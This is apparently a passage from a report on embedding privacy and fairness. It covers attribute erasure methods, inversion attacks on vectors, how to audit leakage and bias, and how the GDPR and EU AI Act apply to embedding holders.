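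Take two women's letters with the vectors (2, 1) and (0, 1), and two men's letters with (0, −1) and (−2, −1). The women's average is (1, 1) and the men's is (−1, −1). For these four vectors, the formula amounts to subtracting the second number from both positions:

| Letter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Second woman | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| First man | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
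| Second man | (−2, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Both averages are now (0, 0), and the difference between the two letters in each group remains. The average squared change is 2. Removing the direction that runs from one group's average to the other's, without rescaling, would also make the averages equal, but the average squared change would be 2.5.

Groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose erasure left the women's letters at −2 and 2 on a line and the men's at −1 and 1. Both groups average 0, so a linear model finds no difference between them, but only the women's letters are more than 1.5 away from zero. A small neural network can learn to identify the women by that distance.

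A study by He and colleagues measured this gap for image embeddings, using about 162,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, four encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, a linear probe scored an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the mathematics requires. On new faces, the linear probe scored 0.54 to 0.55, but a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. The scores may differ for text, but a deployer has no reason to assume that a neural network would fail to recover the erased attribute from text embeddings. Adversarial training had a similar weakness in the tweet experiments.

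### What the task reveals by itself

The correct answers to a task can reveal some information about an attribute. Suppose the agency shares vectors so that a client can find applicants with nursing experience, which 70% of the women and 30% of the men have. Anyone who knows which applicants have that experience can guess an applicant's gender better than chance without seeing the vectors.

To calculate how much better, pick a random woman and a random man and guess that the nurse is the woman. The guess is right if she is a nurse and he is not, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It is wrong in the opposite case, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of pairs the two are the same, and half of those count as right. The AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. In general, the best AUC from the task label alone is

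0.5 + |β| / 2

where β is the difference between the two groups' rates, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling.

They distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is whatever the vectors reveal about the attribute among people with the same task label. If an attacker can tell female nurses from male ones, the vectors reveal something that the job history did not. An AUC above the ceiling proves conditional leakage, but an AUC below it does not rule it out, because an attack can be poor at comparing nurses with other applicants and still be good at comparing nurses with one another.

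### Why one eraser cannot meet both goals

A company might want its vectors to have the same average for women and men overall, and also within each of two groups, nurses and people who are not nurses. He et al. prove that useful vectors cannot meet both conditions when the attribute (here, gender) is associated with the task (here, identifying nurses).

Take any linear score that helps to find nurses, and suppose that it averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender. The second condition then holds. But since 70% of the women are nurses, the women's average is 0.7, and the men's is 0.3. The first condition requires these to be equal. If nurses average g₁ and other applicants g₀, the gap between women and men is

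β · (g₁ − g₀)

This is zero only if β is zero, which means the task carries no information about gender, or if g₁ equals g₀, which means the score can't be used to identify nurses.

An eraser that makes the overall averages equal anyway has to distort the scores. In the simplest case, it lowers every woman's score by 0.4 relative to men's. Female nurses then average 0.6 while male nurses average 1, which disadvantages the women and gives an attacker a way to tell the two groups apart. Isley and colleagues raise a similar objection to removing gender from admissions embeddings.

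### Erasing within each task label

He and colleagues therefore propose TC-LEACE, which makes the average vectors for women and men equal only among people with the same task label. It removes up to two directions, one for the gender difference among nurses and one for the gender difference among other applicants. The data owner needs both gender and task labels to fit it, but can then apply the same formula to every vector without knowing whether the person is a nurse. The overall gap between women and men remains, since anyone with the task labels could infer it anyway.

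They tested the method on image embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. They wanted to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so β was about 0.77 and the ceiling was 0.886. The table gives AUCs for an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

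| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting the tube, same diagnosis, linear attack only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed two common tests here, but the vectors still revealed more than the diagnosis. A linear probe on the fitting data scored 0.5, and the best attack on all images scored 0.804, below the ceiling. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the attack still detected tubes with an AUC of 0.771. LEACE also caused the distortion that the proof predicts, making collapsed lungs harder for a linear model to detect in patients with a tube than in those without.

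LEACE reduced the linear model's accuracy, and TC-LEACE avoided 76% of that loss. TC-LEACE did not protect patients any better, and a neural network could still detect the tube after either method. The gain was small for neural networks that detect collapsed lungs, because LEACE reduced their accuracy by only 0.021. The evidence about patients without a collapsed lung is limited, because each test set contained only 34 images that showed a tube but no collapse.

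A third method, orthogonalisation, made the attribute easier for neural-network attackers to infer. Earlier researchers had proposed it for medical embeddings. It subtracts the overall difference between the groups from each vector according to the patient's attribute. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attackers' AUC was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than with the original vectors. The difference between the groups came mostly from the diagnosis, so subtracting it added a new signal to the vector of every patient who had a tube.

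On the celebrity faces, most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, and TC-LEACE helped little. It avoided about two-thirds of LEACE's main accuracy loss for the most strongly associated third of pairs, but did slightly worse than LEACE for the most weakly associated third. Across all pairs, the benefit was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The proof applies to all embeddings, so the conflict will also arise with text, but researchers would have to measure how large it is for text. For a recruitment agency, the conflict will probably matter most in occupations dominated by one gender.

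### Erasing attributes without demographic labels

Fitting LEACE or TC-LEACE requires knowing the attribute for each person whose vector is used. Many deployers do not have that information, and some may not be allowed to collect it. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead use what people write about themselves.

They collected answers from four question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, together with the "About Me" texts of the people who wrote them. A model had to predict from an answer's vector whether readers had rated it as helpful. The method, H-SAL, removes from these vectors whatever they share with the profile texts:

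1. Embed each answer as x and its author's profile as h.
2. Multiply every number in x by every number in h, and average the results over all the authors. This gives a table Ω that shows which parts of the answers vary together with which parts of the profiles.
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the k directions in the answers' vectors that are most strongly linked to the profiles.
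4. Remove these directions from every answer's vector. If the columns of U are the directions, the new vector is (I − UUᵀ)x.

Profiles mention places, employers, job titles and native languages, so the removed directions should include signals of nationality or status. The researchers removed 50 directions and checked the result with labels the method had not used. The table shows some of the gaps between groups in the share of correct predictions, in percentage points, averaged over three language models.

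| Attribute and site | No erasure | Erasure with labels | Erasure with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Reputation, Stack Overflow | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

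Profiles often worked as well as labels or better, but the comparison is uneven because the method with labels removed far fewer directions. Removing 50 random directions usually changed the gaps much less, so the improvement did not come just from deleting part of the vector. H-SAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points, a noticeable loss when the original models were right only 54% to 71% of the time and guessing would score 50%. The results for gender were weak, and the gender labels were guesses based on users' display names.

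The method depends on people revealing the attribute in their profiles. Shao and colleagues show mathematically that answers must correlate with the attribute if profiles correlate very strongly with both. If both correlations are 0.9 and the relevant directions line up perfectly, the correlation between answers and the attribute must be at least 0.62. If both are 0.7, the formula does not guarantee any correlation. An attribute that people rarely hint at, such as a disability, could stay in the vectors.

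Amina's description of herself would probably begin by saying that she is a children's nurse, so removing everything her letter shares with that description could also remove the experience the agency is looking for. Shao and colleagues measured gaps in prediction but did not test whether a probe could still find the attribute, so smaller gaps do not show that the vectors have become private. The agency could run H-SAL without knowing anyone's gender, but it would need to know the gender of at least some applicants to check whether the method had worked.

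## Measuring how much a set of embeddings exposes

No single score could cover all three kinds of disclosure risk in the vectors Amina's agency uses. An attacker who cannot reconstruct a letter may still infer the writer's age, and a vector that never leaves the agency can still lower her ranking. Even for one kind of disclosure, sensible measures often give conflicting results.

### Text recovery: four measures, four answers

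Suppose a hospital stores the vector of this invented sentence: "Nora Lindqvist, 62, started insulin for type 2 diabetes in May." One attack returns "Nora Lundgren, 62, started insulin for type 2 diabetes in May." Another returns "A patient called Lindqvist is now treating her diabetes with injections."

| Measure | "Nora Lundgren, 62 ..." | "A patient called Lindqvist ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No | No |
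| Word overlap (F1) | 91% | 18% |
| Similarity of the embeddings (made up) | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Surname | Wrong | Right |
| Age | Right | Missing |
| Diagnosis | Right | Right, but less specific |

The first text has ten of the eleven words right but identifies the wrong woman. The second shares only two words with the original, but those two words link the patient to her disease. A hospital that measured only exact match would count both attacks as failures.

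The same conflict appears in real tests. Zhang and colleagues ran ZSinvert on Enron emails embedded with four open encoders:

| Encoder | Embedding similarity | Word overlap (F1) | Emails judged to leak something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.850 | 63.9% | 86% |
| GTE-Qwen | 0.894 | 21.6% | 92% |
| GTE | 0.968 | 34.8% | 82% |
| GTR | 0.929 | 30.0% | 88% |

A different encoder ranks first in each column. GTE has the highest similarity and the fewest emails judged to leak, although those judgments depend on the lenient yes-or-no question described earlier. When Zhang and colleagues added a step that corrects the wording, the text's word overlap with the original rose from 31.8% to 54.4% for GTR on web passages, while its embedding similarity to the original fell from 0.937 to 0.874.

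Measures of meaning can also give bad attacks nearly the same high scores as good ones. BERTScore, for example, compares the vectors of the individual words in two texts. In the November 2026 test of commercial encoders, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, exact match on health prompts was about three times as high for OpenAI's encoder as for GTR-base. Their BERTScores were much closer, at 97.9 out of 100 for OpenAI's encoder and 93.7 for GTR-base.

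Attacks that recover text from embeddings can rank differently when names are counted separately. In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) reran GEIA, which writes whole sentences, and an older attack that returns individual words. On Wikipedia-based text embedded with Sentence-RoBERTa, the older attack scored higher on word overlap, at 35.7% to GEIA's 32.4%, but it recovered 2.4% of the named entities, while GEIA recovered 12.5%.

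*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) scores only the sensitive words. It defines "leakage" as the attack's accuracy on those words and "confidence" as the probability the attack assigns to them. Confidence is useful because an attack may rank the right surname second, and someone with a list of a hospital's patients could then check both names against it.

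### What would the attacker have guessed anyway?

Part of an attack model's success may come from what it learned about language in training, not from the stolen vector. Tragoudaras and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether encoders leak their own training data. They took Wikipedia sentences that the encoders had been trained on, masked the names and places, and embedded the masked sentences. They then compared the log-probability (higher means more likely) that an attack model gave to the original sentence with the one it gave to a version with invented names.

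In one test, the original scored 2.93 higher on the masked words with the embedding and 0.21 higher without it. This is much better evidence that the embedding contributed something than the average over whole sentences. On that average, the original scored 0.46 higher with the embedding but 0.61 higher without it, so the model rated the original as more plausible even without the embedding.

A tester can get a baseline by running the attack with no vector or with another person's vector. Elaasar and Lopes, who tested the commercial encoders, say their study lacks both comparisons. They also suggest checking whether an attacker could do as well by looking up the nearest known text.

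### Attributes: the baseline and the strength of the probe

For attributes, the baseline should be what the recipient could infer without the vector, such as a guess at gender from the job title. The agency should also run its probe among people with the same job title to catch the conditional leakage described earlier.

Shuffling checks the test itself. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, randomly reassigned the right answers among the examples, retrained the probe, and averaged the results of ten such runs. For a numerical attribute such as age, it suggests

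error reduction = 1 − (error of the probe) / (error after shuffling)

If the probe misses applicants' ages by six years on average and the shuffled version misses by ten, the reduction in error is 0.4. If the shuffled version still beats guessing on new people, the test probably has a fault, such as the same person appearing in both halves of the data.

The control tasks described earlier are a stricter form of shuffling, but they can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored about 94% at identifying parts of speech and 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared. Other tests in the same paper ranked the probes the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a vector cannot help with a random task. Each distinct word always received the same random tag, so a vector that identifies the word also helps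 to find its tag.

Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own ability to learn as well as on the information in the embeddings. For a privacy test, the agency should use the strongest probe it can find, because an attacker will do the same.

A weak probe can miss an attribute completely. Suppose two numbers in each letter's vector look like this:

| Letters | First number | Second number |
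|---|---|---|
| Half of the women's | 1 | 1 |
| Other half of the women's | −1 | −1 |
| Half of the men's | 1 | −1 |
| Other half of the men's | −1 | 1 |

Each value of either number is equally common among women and men. Logistic regression only adds up weighted numbers, so it gives everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. A probe that can multiply the two numbers can tell the groups apart, because the product is positive for every woman and negative for every man. An agency that tried only logistic regression would wrongly report that its vectors contained no information about gender. The face images that He and colleagues tested showed a milder version of this problem.

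### Usable information

Usable information puts the strength of the probe into the definition. Vasquez, Domeniconi and Rangwala (2024), in *DispaRisk*, apply this idea to fairness audits. They start with a class of models V, such as all linear probes, and measure the uncertainty that remains about an attribute y when the best model in the class sees the vector e:

H_V(y | e) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(e)[y]

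Here f(e)[y] is the probability that model f assigns to the right answer. Usable information is the uncertainty without the vector minus the uncertainty with it, in bits.

For example, a probe might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to the true genders of four applicants. The values of −log₂ for these probabilities are 0.15, 0.32, 0.74 and 1.74, which average 0.74 bits. If women and men are equally common, the uncertainty without the vector is 1 bit, so the probe has extracted about 0.26 bits. In the table of plus and minus ones, the same vectors contain 0 usable bits for linear probes and 1 bit for probes that can multiply, so a figure in bits means little unless the report names the class of models.

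The individual values are also useful because the average can be low even when the probe predicts a few people's gender almost with certainty. A contractor could single out those people.

Vasquez and colleagues use the measure mainly on outcomes. In their example, a lender uses simple models. Credit scores largely explain approvals in cities, but approvals in rural areas depend on combinations of features that simple models cannot capture. The data may contain equally good information about both groups, but the lender's models can extract less of it for rural applicants. An agency could check in the same way whether its scoring model extracts less information from some groups' letters. The agency would have to estimate the measure on people outside the training data, and estimates are less reliable for small datasets and complex models.

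### Decisions: selection rates, errors and swapped cues

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply through an agency, and 100 of each are well qualified. Past recruiters gave good ratings to 90 of the qualified men and 60 of the qualified women, and to nobody else. A scoring model learns to select exactly the people the recruiters would have chosen. It does this by marking down career breaks, and it ignores names and pronouns.

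| Measure | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants selected | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Share selected among people the recruiters rated good | 100% | 100% | None |
| Share selected among the truly qualified | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Audit bias (change in score when names and pronouns are swapped) | | | None |

*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) also uses the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest, which is 0.67 here. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for employers in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact. But selection rates don't account for who was qualified. If 120 of the women and 80 of the men were qualified, a model that picked 80 qualified people from each group would have equal rates but turn away 40 qualified women.

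Error gaps take merit into account. The usual version, equalized odds, compares the share of suitable people and the share of unsuitable people that the model selects in each group. The weakness of error gaps is that they depend on the record of who was suitable. Measured against the recruiters' own ratings, this model makes no errors, so it shows no gap.

An auditor can measure audit bias without a record of merit, but it would be zero here because the model's output depends on career breaks, which the auditor does not swap.

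### Audits that have to guess race

Many companies do not know their applicants' race, so auditors guess it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two facts:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and that a postcode contains 1% of the state's Black residents and 3% of its White residents. Multiplying the surname and postcode figures gives 0.6 for Black and 1.2 for White, so the method estimates a one-in-three probability that a person with that surname and postcode is Black. If the auditor assigns everyone to their most likely group, they will count this person as White.

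Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured how such guesses affect an audit. They used first names, surnames and postcodes to guess the race of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had also reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'.

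Wrong guesses mix the groups, which should shrink the gap. Only 74% of the people labelled Black had reported being Black, and most of the others were White. Based on each group's real average, the people labelled Black would average $2.08 above White voters' actual average. The people labelled White would average $0.37 above it, because some of them were Black or belonged to other groups with higher premiums. The gap would fall to $1.71.

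The audit with guessed race produced a gap of $3.42 for Black voters. The method for guessing race uses postcodes, and so do the premiums. The method is most likely to label someone Black in a mostly Black area, so its labels partly measure where people live. Mixing the groups shrank the gap, but this link to postcodes widened it. For Hispanic voters the gap fell slightly, from $3.55 to $3.32. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimates for Black voters still differed, with a gap of $2.27 using guessed race and $1.74 using reported race.

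An auditor therefore cannot assume that guessed race gives a cautious estimate. Xin and colleagues advise treating such audits as a diagnostic tool. They also point to the option of having a trusted third party hold the demographic data and run the comparison without showing the data to the company.

The problem could be worse for embeddings. If an auditor guesses race from names and addresses and trains a probe on those guesses, the probe can score well by detecting the names and addresses in the résumés. A high score would show that the guesses can be predicted from the vectors, but the guesses may be a poor guide to race.

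### Fairness results that change with the arithmetic

Computers round numbers, and settings that use less computing power round more. A different chip, a software update or a compressed version of a model can therefore change a score slightly, and someone just above a cut-off can drop below it. Zhang and Chu changed only these settings, keeping models, records and cut-offs fixed, and used data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. Their models scored tables or short descriptions of records and did not use stored text embeddings.

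Small changes in rounding had little effect. One common setting changed 41 of 204,204 decisions by a language model on one type of chip and 39 on another, though the people affected often differed between the chips. None of the tests planned in advance switched between pass and fail.

Stronger compression had a larger effect. A larger language model, asked to classify people as employed or not, selected 45% of them at full precision and 54% when compressed to 8 bits. The difference between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the model went from failing to passing at a tolerance of 5 points. When Zhang and Chu made the compressed version select as many people as the full-precision one, the difference was 5.4 points and it failed again. They do not conclude that compression made the model fairer.

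Fairness audits are still informative despite these changes. No setting changed a result under the four-fifths rule. At the planned cut-offs, every pass or fail that changed was already uncertain given the sample size. Retraining a small neural network from a new random start changed 6 of its 60 results, so ordinary retraining can matter more than rounding. A company could still try several settings and report the one that passes. Zhang and Chu propose that the auditor choose the settings before anyone computes a score and report the full range of results.

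### A test procedure

These studies suggest a procedure that an agency or an outside auditor could follow:

1. **Name the exact vector.** Record the encoder and its version, how the software splits long texts, the length of the vector, and any rounding, noise or erasure. Liu and colleagues showed that a clean result for one vector may not carry over to another from the same model.
2. **Describe the attacker.** State whether the attacker can query the encoder, has leaked texts with their vectors or has only vectors, and what other data about the person comes with them.
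3. **Name the attacks and probes, with their settings.** Seputis and colleagues lacked the exact models, sample sizes and settings for many of the original vec2text experiments, which made them hard to repeat. Include at least one attack that adapts to the defence and at least one nonlinear probe.
4. **Use realistic texts.** They should match the real ones in kind and length. Keep all texts by one person on the same side of the split, and use separate people for tuning a defence and for testing it.
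5. **List the attributes, decisions and pass marks in advance.** Say whether people reported each attribute themselves or someone guessed it.
6. **Run the baselines.** For text, use no vector and another person's vector. For attributes, use shuffled labels and whatever the recipient already knows.
7. **Report several measures with their uncertainty.** Count names, numbers and diagnoses separately from ordinary words. Zhang and Chu left out groups with fewer than 100 test records, and calculated error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases.
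8. **Repeat the test when something changes.** A new encoder, a different way of splitting texts, a new recipient or a better published attack can all make an old result obsolete.

An agency can take some of its test material from published studies. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* tests three attacks on three open encoders, using data that cover 27 types of personal information as well as clinical notes. Elaasar and Lopes have published the code for their test of short English texts. Both studies test whether text can be recovered from embeddings, so the agency would need other data to test whether embeddings reveal unstated attributes or affect decisions. It would also need much longer texts if it embeds whole résumés.

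### An example report

Fernhill Recruitment, a fictional agency, wants to send its vectors to a contractor. The numbers below are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Database | 40,000 résumés of about 400 words, one vector for each |
| Vector tested | All 1,536 numbers, without noise or rounding |
| Attacker | Contractor who can query the encoder and has 2,000 résumés with their vectors |
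| Attacks | Vec2text trained on résumés, ZSinvert and ALGEN; best result shown |
| Exact match | 0 of 1,000 résumés (0–0.4%) |
| Surname recovered | 6% (5–8%); 0.2% with another person's vector |
| Latest job title recovered | 71% (68–74%); 9% with another person's vector |
| Attribute data | 3,000 applicants who stated their gender and age, 600 of them kept for testing; equal groups |
| Gender | Linear probe 74%, neural probe 79% (76–82%), guess from job title 66% |
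| Over 50 | Linear probe 58%, neural probe 71% (67–75%), guess from job title 57% |
| Race | Not tested, because too few applicants stated it |
| Shortlisted | 10.9% of 5,000 men and 9.1% of 5,000 women; ratio 0.83 (0.74–0.94) |
| Later good performers shortlisted | 68% of men and 61% of women; gap 7 points (−4 to 18) |
| Audit bias | Male versions score 0.08 points higher out of 5 (0.03–0.13) |
| Other numerical settings | 12 of 10,000 shortlist decisions change; ratio between 0.83 and 0.84 |
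| Next test | When the encoder, the export or the known attacks change, and after a year at the latest |

The contractor could learn most applicants' latest jobs and about one surname in 17 from this export, and could infer gender more accurately than from the job title alone. The export would look harmless if the agency measured only exact match. The linear probe predicts age no better than the job title does, so an agency that used only that probe would have missed the age signal that the neural probe found.

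The shortlist passes the four-fifths rule, but the interval around the ratio extends below 0.8, so Fernhill needs more data before it can claim a pass. The error gap is even less certain, and it covers only people employers hired.

Given these results, Fernhill should not send the full vectors. It could send only the answers the contractor needs, or test a shortened vector in the same way.

### What a pass is worth

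Critics can object that such tests cover only known attacks. Noise of 0.01, for example, passed early tests, but a later attack by Wang and colleagues regained most of the accuracy that the noise had removed. Even before that, ZSinvert had scored about the same on GTR vectors with this noise (53.8% word overlap) as without it (54.4%), provided that the attacker could query the encoder without noise. A thief can also keep stolen vectors for years until a better attack exists, and the agency cannot change those copies.

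The objection applies to passed tests, but a failed test is still informative. If an attack recovers 71% of job titles today, later research will not make those vectors safer. A test can also show that one way of splitting or shortening texts exposes more than another, or that a defence does nothing. The agency can act on those results without knowing what attackers will be able to do in five years.

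The objection is also much weaker for decisions. An agency that tests its own scoring model on its actual applicants doesn't have to account for a future attacker. The results become outdated if the model or the applicants change, but the agency can see when either happens.

An agency should not drop encryption or access controls, or publish its vectors, because they passed a test for leaks. Lasting protection against unknown attacks requires either keeping the vectors secret or using a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which makes them less useful.

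## What embedding providers owe under the law and what they should owe

If Amina's agency is in the European Union, she can ask it to show her the personal data it holds about her, correct it and, in many cases, erase it. A company that holds only the vector of her letter has the same duties to her only if the vector counts as personal data. US law focuses more on decisions than on data, so the main question there is who is legally responsible for a biased score. Neither legal system has special rules for embeddings, so companies have to work out their duties from general rules.

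### When a vector is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and all other information is anonymous and falls outside it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) on how to tell the two apart. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the draft was open for comment until 30 October, so it may still change.

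A cover letter plainly relates to its writer. So does its vector, because the EDPB accepts that information can relate to a person even if the link appears only after processing. The board also describes data that a company clearly uses to evaluate a specific individual as an easy case. Vectors that rank applicants fit that description, so the agency can't treat them as anonymous.

Identifiability is harder to judge when the holder of the embeddings has no names. A person is identifiable if the holder could distinguish them from others, and so treat them differently, by means it is reasonably likely to use. For the data to count as anonymous, the chance of this must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. The EDPB takes account of cost, time and foreseeable advances in technology. A company that couldn't run vec2text may still have the means if it could easily hire someone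 who can. A contract that forbids inversion does not count as a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try.

### Singling out, linking and inference

In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor asked whether someone could single out a person in a dataset, link records about them or infer something about them. The 2026 draft updates these three tests. Data that passes all three is anonymous, and data that fails one needs a closer look. The EDPB wrote the tests for all kinds of data, so applying them to vectors requires analysis, though Liu and colleagues refer to the same three risks in their study of hospital vectors.

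A dataset fails the first test if it contains a combination of values that only one person has. A table of age bands and regions may have many identical rows, but two different letters almost never produce the same 1,536 numbers, so a database with one vector per person will nearly always fail. That alone does not make the vectors personal data, because it may still be impossible to identify the person behind a unique row.

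Linking means matching records about the same person. A holder with access to the encoder could embed Amina's public profile and look for the closest stored vector. If fifty children's nurses have similar vectors, this would not identify her, but the postcode and certifications stored next to each vector might. Adding noise is an unreliable defence, because the EDPB warns that noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways. The board expects opinion surveys without demographic details to pass, so a vector of a one-line survey comment has a better chance.

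The inference test covers conclusions about one identifiable person that depend on the data itself and could affect that person's rights or interests. In the EDPB's example, someone might infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the statement is still anonymous because the inference rests on a fact about people in general. Guessing that Amina is a woman because most nurses are women also rests on a general fact. Using a probe to predict that she is over 50 is different because the probe needs her vector. The EDPB suggests checking whether the inference still works after removing the person's own record. A tester can make a similar check by running an attack with another person's vector.

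The result must also be reliable enough to act on. In an EDPB example, an analyst correctly infers one employee's salary from a dataset but can't tell which employee it is. The EDPB concludes that this technique is not effective. An attacker has to query the encoder to confirm a guess, so weak attacks on vectors alone may not make the data personal. But anonymisation has to work for everyone, so if an attack reliably exposes ten of 40,000 applicants, the whole set counts as personal data unless the agency treats those ten records separately.

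### One vector, several holders

The same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handled the failure, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning they could not be traced to a person without extra information. It had not told the people who commented that Deloitte would receive their comments.

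The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone. It also held that an opinion is by its nature closely linked to the person who expresses it. That holding matters for embedded reviews and complaints, which often discuss a product or a company more than their author. The SRB had to tell people about recipients when it collected their comments, and the court assessed that duty from the SRB's point of view. By the same reasoning, Amina's agency has to tell applicants who will receive their vectors, even if the recipient can't identify anyone.

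The EDPB adds that a company processing data on a client's behalf has to judge whether the data is personal from the client's point of view, a rule that matters a great deal for embedding providers. In one of the board's examples, a retailer sends excerpts from customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for both because the retailer can identify the customers. In another, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. Because the institute sets its own purposes for using the data, it can judge the data by whether it could identify the patients itself.

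| Holder | What it has | Likely status of Amina's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agency | Name, letter and vector | Personal data |
| Provider of a hosted encoder, working for the agency | Letter and vector | Personal data |
| Database host, working for the agency | Vector | Personal data, even if the host can't read it |
| Independent research institute | Vector | Depends on what the institute could recover or link |
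| Provider of downloadable weights | Neither | No vector to assess |

The GDPR therefore applies to a database host even if it stores only numbers. The host has to secure the data, follow its client's instructions, report breaches to the client, and delete or return the data when the contract ends.

A vector can also contain sensitive data, such as facts about health, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The EDPB notes that a whole dataset counts as sensitive when it mixes sensitive and ordinary data that nobody can process separately. If one sentence of a letter mentions an illness, the letter's embedding is a natural example, because the vector doesn't store that sentence separately.

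An encoder might itself contain personal data from its training texts. The French data protection authority, CNIL, tells developers to check for this whenever they train a model on personal data. According to CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, a developer who concludes that the GDPR does not apply to a model must be able to show regulators the analysis. The guidance also applies to companies that publish weights and never see a customer's text.

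### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU law on data protection, cookies, data sharing and AI (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal data for a company merely because somebody else could identify the individual. Companies that hold vectors for their own purposes and can't read them would have had the most to gain.

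The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the new definition in February 2026. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports that they otherwise endorsed most of the package. The member states also rejected it. Their position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they want to add wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable.

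The change is not yet law. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). That may be difficult, since *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, counts more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy. Until the institutions agree, the existing definition and the court's ruling determine whether a vector is personal data.

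### What the AI Act asks of component suppliers

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by how risky their use is. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, judging creditworthiness, deciding educational admissions, and pricing life and health insurance. A résumé ranker built on embeddings is therefore high-risk if it evaluates candidates. The act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile individuals.

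Most duties fall on the company that puts the finished system on the market, which the act calls the "provider". A vendor of résumé-ranking software is therefore a provider, but the supplier of the encoder usually is not. The vendor must examine its training data for bias, document the system, protect it against attacks, including those on confidentiality, and allow for human oversight. The agency that uses the system must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the results, keep logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system.

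The encoder's supplier has a narrower duty under Article 25(4), which requires it to agree in writing with the vendor on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. The act does not specify whether this includes tests for inversion or gender signals. A vendor could reasonably ask for them because it must look for bias and defend against attacks on confidentiality, though this is an interpretation of the act.

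Components released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless they are general-purpose AI models. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a model belongs to that category if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, images or video. An encoder that returns only vectors would usually not qualify. A vendor that builds on an open encoder may therefore have nobody to ask and have to run the tests itself.

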